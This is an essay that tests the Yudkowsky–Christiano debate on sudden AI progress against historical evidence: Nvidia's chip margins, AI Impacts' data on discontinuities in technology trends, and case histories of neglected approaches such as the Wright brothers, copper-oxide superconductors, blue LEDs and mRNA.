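- **Inexploitable.** The price may be wrong, but no one can make money from knowing it. Houses in a booming city may be far too expensive, and because there is no good way to sell a house short, sceptics can only decline to buy.
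- **Adequate.** The system has already taken the cheap opportunities to do good. A medical system is inadequate if it ignores a known way to save thousands of lives for a few dollars each.

Share prices of large companies are usually efficient, and therefore inexploitable. But a system can be inexploitable and still badly inadequate, so the absence of easy profits doesn't prove that people are doing sensible things.

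He gave three causes. Sometimes the people who decide gain nothing by deciding well. Sometimes they lack information that others have, and the others can't prove that they have it. An investor who listens to ten confident founders, for example, may be unable to tell which one is right. And sometimes a system is stuck in a state that no one can escape by acting alone. Scientists send their best papers to prestigious journals because hiring committees count them, and committees count them because the best papers go there. If one scientist sends her best papers elsewhere, she only harms her career.

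Yudkowsky's example of the first cause is the Bank of Japan. Prices in Japan were flat or falling for many years, and he sided with economists who thought the central bank should create far more money. He believed its failure to do so had cost the country trillions of dollars. No trader could capture any of that money, because share prices already reflected the bank's caution, and the bank's governors earned no more if the economy grew. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, changed course, and Yudkowsky took the better growth that followed as evidence for his view. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, because inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the next eight years.

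His other example is a gain he could take himself. His partner had winter depression, and a bright light box, the usual treatment, hadn't worked. Yudkowsky found no studies of much stronger light, so he hung about 130 LED bulbs in their home, and he reported that it helped. No company would have earned much by proving the idea, since anyone can buy light bulbs. In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues published a small randomised trial comparing very bright whole-room light with an ordinary light box. Both groups improved a great deal, with no significant difference between them.

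A gain that nobody is in a position to claim, like the Bank of Japan's, stays unclaimed. A sudden jump in AI needs a case more like the light bulbs, where the system as a whole neglects a gain that some individual or group can take because they have unusual goals, patience or knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks this is common in the history of technology. He said Christiano's essay reads as if AI will develop in dath ilan, a world in Yudkowsky's fiction where markets forecast a pandemic and vaccine factories are already running when it arrives.

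The idea of secrets that Yudkowsky invoked against Christiano comes from Peter Thiel's business book *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters. The book distinguishes secrets from conventions, which everyone already knows, and mysteries, which nobody can find out. Thiel claims that great companies start from a secret. Airbnb, for instance, saw that many people had spare rooms and many travellers wanted them, while hotels served neither group. Thiel complains that belief in efficient markets discourages people from looking for secrets, since it implies that anything worth finding would already have been found.

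Christiano's view allows for some secrets. As Yudkowsky understands it, a secret can survive where the industry is tiny and the invention almost worthless at first, as he thinks was true of the Wright brothers' aeroplane. So they disagree mainly about whether a secret can survive when the reward for finding it is very large and obvious.

Reviewers were generally kinder to the economics in *Inadequate Equilibria* than to its advice. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called it a book of theodicy, an attempt to explain how a world run by the invisible hand could contain so much that is bad. He was less sure about its defence of trusting one's own judgement over that of experts. Gregory Lewis argued against that position directly in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He held that a person who disagrees with the experts should nearly always adopt their view, because someone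 who disagrees with them and is mistaken feels just as confident.

That objection applies to AI as well. A small laboratory that believes it has found what everyone else missed is usually wrong, and Yudkowsky doesn't say otherwise. But the objection concerns how much any one contrarian should trust an idea. If a thousand contrarians try different ideas and 999 fail, the one success can still advance the field suddenly. Another weakness of *Inadequate Equilibria* is that Yudkowsky chose the examples. They show that neglected gains exist, but they don't help estimate how common such gains are.

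### Nvidia's markup

It is easier to measure how quickly competitors respond to a profit everybody can see than to study a secret while it is still secret. That is why Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, came up in the 2021 exchange. Christiano said that its graphics chips sold at ten times their cost because of its lead over rivals. Yudkowsky remarked that this seemed very un-Christiano-like. Christiano replied that Nvidia hadn't historically sold many chips, so there had been little money to attract competitors. He guessed that the lead wouldn't last, pointing to how quickly Google had caught up by making its own AI chips, TPUs. He expected buyers to move away from graphics chips eventually, and the markup to shrink.

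He admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for Nvidia's customers, and that in the previous year he had moved his own money from Nvidia to other chip companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He was happy to bet that Nvidia would fall behind TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen roughly eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

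Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. At a margin of m, the price is 1/(1 − m) times the cost, so Christiano's factor of ten corresponds to a margin of 90%. NVIDIA publishes its gross margin for the whole company, including networking equipment, gaming chips and complete servers. Estimates for single chips come only from outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* reports the financial firm Raymond James's cost estimate for the H100, an AI chip that reached buyers in volume in 2023. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis put the same chip's margin above 85%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives an estimate for its successor, the B200.

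| What | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company, quarter to October 2021 | 65.2% | 2.9 |
| H100 chip, costing about $3,320 and selling for $25,000–30,000 | 87–89% | 7.5–9 |
| B200 chip, costing about $6,400 | about 80% | about 5 |
| Whole company, quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| Whole company, quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |

Nvidia as a whole now charges a larger markup than it did in 2021, on sales about 16 times as large. In the quarter to October 2026 it made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion. The markup on a single chip seems to have fallen between the H100 and the B200, as Christiano predicted, but the two estimates use different methods. The H100 figure uses street prices, and Epoch AI counts only the chip module, not the server around it.

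The multiple may fall slightly next quarter, to about 3.5, because Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Competitors may not be the cause. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing. Memory already made up nearly half the cost of a B200, so memory chip makers are well placed to take a share of the profit. There is no sign that sales are weakening. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the following financial year from 70% to 75%.

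Competitors did respond to Nvidia's profit. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing power than any other company, mostly in its own chips. Google also did well on price. According to Epoch AI, some custom chips give more performance per dollar than Nvidia's because Nvidia's margin is so high.

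Most other buyers have kept paying Nvidia's prices, partly because of its software. *What crash?*, a 2025 essay on the company's prospects, attributes Nvidia's margins to its monopoly on efficient computing with a complete set of supporting tools, and notes that AMD's chips offer more operations per dollar. Researchers have also largely stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that scientific papers mention. Mentions of AMD's rose from 251 to 472 in a year, but challengers as a group had barely weakened Nvidia's position. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training models to running them. Demand has probably mattered as much as software. When buyers want more chips than the whole industry can make, a new supplier can sell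 everything it produces without forcing anyone to cut prices.

The buyers include five American cloud companies that owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Each could save billions of dollars a year by avoiding the markup. If these customers have not brought down a profit that has been visible in every quarterly report for five years, visible profits can last much longer than Christiano expected. He gave no date, and the falling markup on individual chips may be the beginning of what he described, but stock prices would have reflected the same information within a day.

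Nvidia is better evidence that a company can keep a lead than that it can make a sudden jump. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That is an improvement of nearly 50% a year over nine years, spread across successive generations of chips. These regular improvements have kept Nvidia ahead of its competitors. AI models may be easier to catch up with than chips, since a rival can copy a training method without building a new factory.

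## Do heavily researched technologies jump less often?

Nvidia works in a crowded field, one where many funded people are already trying to improve the same measure, and its chips have improved steadily. Christiano expects steady progress to be normal in crowded fields. If he is right, sudden jumps should occur mainly in measures that few people were trying to improve. Shah's starting estimate of 5% also depends on the historical record. The largest body of evidence on both points is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues last revised substantially in 2020.

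### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by offering a bounty, asking on Facebook and Quora, and searching for images of abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers then looked for measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

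AI Impacts extended each past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured a discontinuity as the years of progress in a new record minus the years that had passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the record is back on trend. AI Impacts also left out measures that start from zero, where any first step is infinitely large.

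Many old trends are too short or uneven to predict from, so a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". It found 88 jumps worth ten or more years of progress, of which 20 were robust. Of those 20, 14 were worth at least a century. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, since one event can move several measures. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of the 14.

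The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend line used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend for Royal Navy warships if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that fits the data better. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere separately estimated about 40 years. The size also depends on what is measured. A German gun of 1918 produced a 227-year jump in the height reached by any man-made object. For the height reached by a person, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) gives only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, a 23-year jump from Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight into space.

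### How common are jumps?

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because people had suggested these technologies as apparent examples of abrupt progress. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had no interest in jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample). His method was quicker and more subjective than AI Impacts', since he mostly judged each technology by reading its Wikipedia article. He warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many.

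Some of Sempere's judgements can be checked against better data. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies in which he saw a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had such a jump at some point. Sempere himself guessed four. Shah pointed out that even a 24% chance of a big jump over the whole history of a field is compatible with a 5% chance at one particular moment, such as when AI first reaches human level.

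Neither sample records how many people worked on each measure beforehand. The nearest substitute is a comparison in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) between measures of a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, and all other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Three measures came close to the overall value of an activity, such as the real price of books, and none of them jumped. People work hardest on what they value most, so this pattern fits Christiano's view. But the value measures were the hardest to reconstruct, and patchy data can hide a jump.

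Transatlantic passenger speed received more attention in some periods than in others, which allows a comparison within one measure. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and speeds rose in small steps, with one jump of ten years. In the aircraft era, jumps of around 20 years were common. By then record crossings mattered less, and the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used a plane built in 1965. AI Impacts regards this as weak support for the idea that neglected measures jump more. The support is weak because the vehicles changed along with the amount of attention.

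### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts did not score its ten events for crowding. The answers below are judgements based mostly on its case histories.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Were many funded people improving it? | Was there a threshold? | Did spending jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | No | No | Probably |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | On ships, but few on ocean cables | Yes | Yes |
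| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Few for size alone | No | Yes |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 | No | No | Probably |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes | Yes | Yes, during the war |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | Yes | No | Probably |
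| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | Only with chemical explosives | Yes | Yes, enormously |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Warmest working temperature | 140 | Some | No | Yes, after a 1986 discovery |

The jumps in aviation, rocketry and explosives, the busiest fields, all involved thresholds. The main exception to this pattern is the George Washington Bridge. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the 1924 design had a main span more than twice as long as that of any earlier suspension bridge. Its engineer left out the usual stiffening because he relied on an unproven theory that a long deck's own weight would hold it steady. The jump seems to have come from a single good idea in a profession with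 many engineers. But its size depends on which trend line is chosen, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* describes data that fit neither a straight line nor an exponential.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other reasonable trend lines give more than 3,000.

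Physics explains most of the jump in explosive power from chemical to nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives release the energy in the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release energy from inside the nucleus. A kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of uranium holds about 80 million megajoules. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, adds that inventors could not have started with a weak version, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which exploded with the force of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

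Physicists came to believe an atomic bomb was possible only around 1939. Within a few years the United States had spent about $2 billion on it, roughly 1% of a year's national output. The spending brought the bomb sooner, but it probably didn't make the jump larger. Grace argues that if a country had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, it would have had none and then suddenly had powerful ones. More competitors could not have divided the advance into small steps.

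The jump almost disappears when the measure is explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, not counting research and factories, while TNT cost about $10,400 per ton. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) considers the explanation that people carry out projects as soon as they are barely worth the money, so nothing is ever suddenly a bargain. She rejects it for the bomb because nobody had considered the project earlier and turned it down. She finds more support for the idea that people search hard for improvements in what they care about and find many small ones.

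Even that support is limited, because these figures leave out the cost of delivery. One bomber with an atomic bomb did as much damage as a large fleet with conventional bombs, and planes and crews cost far more than the explosives they carried. Destruction per dollar, which was closer to what the generals wanted, may well have jumped with delivery included.

### Crossing an ocean

John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in June 1919 in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving by small steps for 16 years, but this hadn't affected the Atlantic record because a crossing required a range of 1,600 miles or so. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far in 1903, its speed would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. By the time planes had the necessary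 range, their speed was 351 years ahead.

An intercontinental missile's range depends on its speed, because it coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the missile then covers a distance R at a horizontal speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, that is nearly 7,000 knots. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the fastest earlier crossing was by an aircraft in 1945, at 288 knots, and the Soviet R-7 of 1957 has an estimated speed of about 10,000 knots. A missile slow enough to avoid a jump worth a century of earlier progress would have travelled less than 300 kilometres.

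Both superpowers were paying for rockets by then, but crossing speed still jumped. The range and speed of rockets had been rising more gradually, so Grace thinks someone watching those trends could have predicted the jump. Competition helps people foresee a jump like this only if they are following the right measure.

The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, shows how narrow such a jump can be. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. The value of a cable was obvious, but investors had lost confidence, and the promoter, Cyrus Field, needed years to find new backers. Nobody else laid a cable before the next working one in 1866.

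### Records that few people wanted

The *Great Eastern* was so far ahead of its time largely because there was little reason to build it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. The ship lost money for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

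The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, could send a shell about 25 miles up, compared with the 4.5 miles or so that a balloon reached in 1803. The gun's shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Christiano would expect jumps like this. They are also a poor basis for predicting progress in AI, where developers are competing for abilities that people will pay for.

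### Costs that fall steadily

Computer chips, solar cells and batteries have attracted many engineers, and their costs have mostly fallen along steady curves. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper a year from 1980 onwards. The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, an average of 12% a year. New inventions often only continue the existing curve. William Nordhaus's 2007 history of computing costs shows hardly any change in the pace of improvement around 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor that nearly all chips now use.

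An experience curve links cost to the total number of units ever made. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that each doubling of total production cuts cost by a fixed percentage. If each doubling cuts cost by 20% and total production grows 40% a year, production doubles about every two years and cost falls about 10% a year. With steady growth like this, Wright's law looks almost the same as the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

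Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They forecast costs from past dates and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year forecast ahead.

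*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, gives a more usable account of forecast errors, using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random surprise. If the surprises have a standard deviation K and the forecaster has m years of data, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is roughly K√(τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from future surprises, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average.

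If a product's cost falls 10% a year, K is 0.15 and there are 30 years of data, the ten-year forecast is 35% of today's cost, and about two times in three the actual cost will be between 20% and 60% of today's. Farmer and Lafond found that a surprise in one year often carries over into the next, so actual errors are larger than this range implies. A ten-year discontinuity would still require the cost to fall by more than two-thirds in a single year, which is about seven standard deviations from normal and would practically never happen if this model is right.

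The set contains only technologies that lasted long enough and sold well enough to leave a long record of costs. It includes many ordinary industrial chemicals, whose costs also moved fairly steadily even though they received far less research spending than chips. Steady costs may therefore have causes other than crowding.

DNA sequencing is an awkward case for the argument. Governments and companies had spent billions on it, and the cost per human genome at large American centres had been falling by about 35% a year. Then the centres switched to a new generation of machines, and the cost fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 a year later. By AI Impacts' method, this 20-fold drop was only about six years ahead of trend, because costs were already falling so fast.

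### Which field was crowded?

Shah reviewed Sempere's 12 big jumps and found that most of them did not count against his view. He attributed the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight to physics. He accepted the printing press as a jump, but noted that scribes spent perhaps 25,000 person-years a year copying books while very few people looked for a better way. He thought nobody had been trying to maximise the use of petroleum. That left rockets and aluminium as the most likely jumps in something people cared about. Shah said he knew little about most of these fields.

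This kind of sorting is a problem because people can always do it after the fact. A commenter on the 2021 exchange pointed out that few people were researching heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers came along, but rather more were researching flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group built transformative AI with some unexpected "Technology X", a defender of Christiano's view could say that AI was crowded but the field of Technology X was not, and no jump could then count against the theory.

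Christiano's answer concerned progress on a task, whatever the method. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He thinks this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a big industry people notice it and invest heavily while it is still behind. Both methods then improve steadily, and anyone can see that the new one will overtake the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

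This makes the claim testable, because anyone can name a task in advance, but some counterexamples remain. Many people cared about crossing the Atlantic quickly, and aircraft overtook liners in a single flight. Christiano could correctly reply that the progress of aircraft was visible beforehand, but he couldn't say the same of the atomic bomb, since there was no progress to watch before 1939. The commenter also doubted that a period of catching up would give much protection with AI, because a system might be dangerous well before it was polished enough to sell.

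### What a fair test would need

The historical evidence moderately supports a narrower claim than Christiano's. Heavy research probably makes jumps rarer when a partial improvement is useful, as a slightly cheaper solar cell is. There is no good evidence that it makes them rarer when an improvement is useless until it passes some threshold, or when it depends on a fact no one has discovered yet.

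In 2020 Grace listed as open questions whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them and what a more random sample would show. Nobody appears to have investigated the two together since. To do so, researchers would have to choose trends at random, define each field's boundaries and estimate the effort going into it, all before looking for jumps.

Testing whether heavily researched technologies jump less often would also take a lot of data. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend, even among trends chosen for looking abrupt. Suppose researchers compared 100 heavily researched trends with 100 lightly researched ones, each with a century of records, and heavy research really did halve the rate of jumps. They would expect about five jumps in the first group and ten in the second. If heavy research made no difference, chance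 would still produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

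## When have neglected approaches paid off?

A neglected approach is a line of research that few people fund or pursue, although more could. Individual histories can show how such an approach succeeds, which counts of jumps in long trends can't. In each of the five cases below, a small group succeeded by a route that larger or better-funded groups had avoided. All five are famous successes, so they don't show how often neglected approaches work. The few studies relevant to that question are discussed after the cases.

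### The Wright brothers

Around 1900, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was the favourite to build the first piloted aeroplane. His reputation came from a five-year programme in which two of his steam-powered models flew most of a mile in 1896, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. The War Department then gave him $50,000, and the Smithsonian added $20,000, according to Century Archives. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, spent about $1,000 of their own money. Langley's full-size machine had a 52-horsepower engine, as Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome* notes, while the Wrights' engine produced about 12. Langley had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, when his machine crashed twice in late 1903. The Wrights flew nine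 days after the second crash.

When the Wright brothers began their work, probably a few dozen people in Europe and America were seriously trying to fly. Most of them concentrated on lift and power, and wanted a machine that would stay level by itself. The Wrights thought the pilot should balance the machine, as a cyclist does, so they worked on control first, using gliders. They also distrusted the published figures for lift, so in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

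The Wright brothers' first powered flights, on 17 December 1903, were short. The longest covered 852 feet, less than a fifth of the distance Langley's unpiloted model had flown in 1896. In September 1904 they flew a full circle, and a year later they flew 24 miles. Henri Farman made Europe's first officially recorded circular flight in January 1908, more than three years after theirs. The Wrights had stopped flying in late 1905 while they looked for a buyer, and they let almost nobody see the machine. After they flew in public in 1908, their lead disappeared within about a year.

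Somebody could have built a controllable glider decades earlier, but a petrol engine light enough for flight did not exist until the 1890s. Powered flight might therefore have come five or ten years sooner. The case fits Christiano's view of secrets fairly well.

### Superconductors made of copper oxide

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature rose from 4.2 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23.3 K in 1973, then stopped rising. Physicists around the world were looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, mostly among metal alloys.

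Superconductivity researchers had reasons to avoid oxides. *Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2022) describes the rules of thumb that grew up around Bernd Matthias, whose group led the search for superconductors in the 1950s and early 1960s. Two unwritten ones were to stay away from oxygen and magnetism. The rule against oxygen was looser than it sounds, as *Epilogue* (2015) points out that Matthias himself took an interest in oxide superconductors, some of which superconducted at up to 12 K. Theory also discouraged researchers, because physicists thought the standard explanation of superconductivity ruled out anything much above 30 K.

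Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began looking for superconductors among oxides in 1983, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. IBM was a very rich company, but the two of them had little equipment of their own, and Bednorz had to take measurements late in the evening on another group's apparatus (Bednorz and Müller, 1987, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*). Two years of work on nickel compounds produced nothing. In late 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The French group was interested in catalysis and had reported the oxide's conductivity only down to −100 °C. Bednorz made a series of related samples in a day. In January 1986 one of them showed a sudden drop in resistance at 11 K, and within two weeks he and Müller had raised that temperature to 35 K.

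Rivals quickly reproduced the result. Paul Chu of the University of Houston read the paper on 8 November 1986 and had reproduced its result by Thanksgiving, according to *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (Chu, 2017). A Tokyo group confirmed it the same month. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2015) credits Chu, M. K. Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and their teams with reaching 93 K in 1987, using a related compound containing yttrium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, hundreds of laboratories were at work, and groups in the United States, China, Japan and Europe passed 90 K in the first months of that year.

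Bednorz and Müller's record of 35 K was about 25 years ahead of the straight-line trend from 1911 to 1973, but the researchers who followed them made a larger jump, to 92 K. AI Impacts counts that second step as 140 years of progress, because the record had risen by only 0.41 K a year between 1911 and 1986. Kortum's search model would predict such a burst of quick gains if a success opens a new approach. Most competitors arrived only after Bednorz and Müller had shown where to look, so competition didn't divide the gains into small steps.

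Bednorz and Müller mention that chemists in Bordeaux studied layered copper oxides in 1973 and a Soviet group did in 1979, both with chemical uses in mind. If either group had cooled the right sample far enough, the discovery of high-temperature superconductivity could have come several years earlier, possibly thirteen.

Copper-oxide superconductors have had much less effect on the world than the excitement about them suggested. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) reports that the record transition temperature reached 135 K within seven years of the first copper-oxide result. Chu wrote in 2017 that commercially viable devices were still not available.

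### Blue light

Engineers had red and green light-emitting diodes (LEDs) by the end of the 1960s, but they needed blue to make white light. Everyone in the industry knew a good blue LED would be valuable. Scientific American's *Blue Chip* (2000) reports analysts' estimates that large companies and a couple of dozen universities had spent roughly $1 billion on the problem since the 1960s.

In the 1980s there were two main candidate materials for blue LEDs, and nearly everyone chose zinc selenide. Shuji Nakamura, an engineer at the small Japanese company Nichia, chose gallium nitride. Nakamura (2014), in *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, recalls that about 500 people attended the zinc selenide sessions at a Japanese physics conference in 1992. About five attended the gallium nitride session, including the chairman, the speaker and Nakamura.

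Most researchers had good evidence for preferring zinc selenide to gallium nitride. Experts believed that an efficient LED could tolerate no more than 1,000 defects per square centimetre. Zinc selenide, grown on an available base crystal, had fewer than that, while gallium nitride had about a billion. An LED also needs a p-type layer, which has a surplus of positive charge carriers, and nobody could make one from gallium nitride. Akasaki's *Fascinated Journeys into Blue Light* (2014) adds that theorists had argued it was impossible. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* reports that most groups had stopped exploring gallium nitride by 1980.

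Isamu Akasaki kept going, and at Nagoya University he and his student Hiroshi Amano grew good gallium nitride crystals in 1985 and a p-type layer in 1989. Nakamura started work on the material that year, mainly for career and commercial reasons. He wanted a doctorate, which required published papers, and few people were publishing on gallium nitride. He also told Scientific American that he didn't want to compete with big companies, which would outsell Nichia even if he succeeded with zinc selenide. The material's neglect was therefore part of its appeal to him. An efficient market relies on people moving to where there is less competition, but in this case very few did.

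Nichia's chief executive agreed to Nakamura's request for about $3.3 million and a year abroad to learn how to grow crystals from vapour. Nakamura then spent about a year and a half rebuilding his reactor every morning and testing it every afternoon. His diodes emitted 42 microwatts in 1991 and 125 in 1993. On 20 October 1993 a rival, Toyoda Gosei, announced a gallium nitride LED of 70 microwatts, made without a p-type layer. Nichia announced one of 1,500 microwatts on 30 November. LEDinside's *30th Anniversary of the High Brightness Blue LED* (2024) quotes the headline in a Japanese business newspaper, "Blue LED, 100 times brighter", and describes the surprise that it came from a company known for supplying materials. Most uses need an LED of well over 1,000 microwatts, so the first useful product was also much brighter than the ones before it.

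Rivals were slow to catch up, even though Nakamura wrote or co-wrote 146 papers between 1991 and 1999. Nakamura (1998), in *Light emission moves into the blue*, says that other groups could not make p-type gallium nitride for several years after 1989. Scientific American reported in 2000 that companies including Sony, Toshiba and Hewlett-Packard had not matched Nichia's devices, and attributed much of this to Nakamura's ability to alter his own reactor in hours when others needed months. But Nichia had only 40% of the nitride LED market in 1999, so having the best product didn't shut its rivals out. Zinc selenide never became a competitor, because its lasers lasted only about 100 hours.

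Gallium nitride was available long before anyone used it to make a good blue LED. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014) traces serious interest in the material to the electronics company Philips in the late 1950s. Philips could produce only tiny crystals of it, so the company turned to another material. In 1971, chemists first grew gallium nitride from the kind of vapour later used to make good blue LEDs, but almost nobody used the method for this material until Akasaki took it up in 1979. A larger effort could plausibly have produced a good blue LED five or ten years earlier.

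The effect on lighting took about 20 years. In 2000, white LEDs were expensive and generally no more efficient than ordinary bulbs. By 2014, the best gave about 300 lumens per watt, compared with 16 for an ordinary bulb, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Blue LEDs* (2014).

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. If doctors could inject it, a patient's own cells would make a drug or vaccine. Researchers had been making mRNA in the laboratory since 1984, and in 1990 a group showed that mouse muscle would produce proteins from injected mRNA. But the molecule breaks down easily and provokes inflammation because the immune system mistakes it for a virus. Most researchers trying to deliver genes worked with DNA or modified viruses. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, stayed with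 mRNA. Her grant applications kept failing, and the university demoted her in 1995.

In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, the immunologist Drew Weissman and two colleagues reported a way to avoid the immune reaction. Natural human RNA contains many chemically altered building blocks. When they put altered blocks such as pseudouridine into synthetic RNA, the immune cells in their experiments mostly did not react to it. In 2008 they showed that the altered mRNA also produced more protein than unaltered mRNA.

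This first step was a laboratory result, and hardly anyone reacted to it. Elie Dolgin's *The Tangled History of mRNA Vaccines* (2021) reports that in 2010 the university licensed the patent to a small supplier of laboratory materials for $300,000. The supplier later collected hundreds of millions of dollars from Moderna and BioNTech. Neglected ideas rarely have a price, but this one did, and the price was too low by a factor of at least several hundred.

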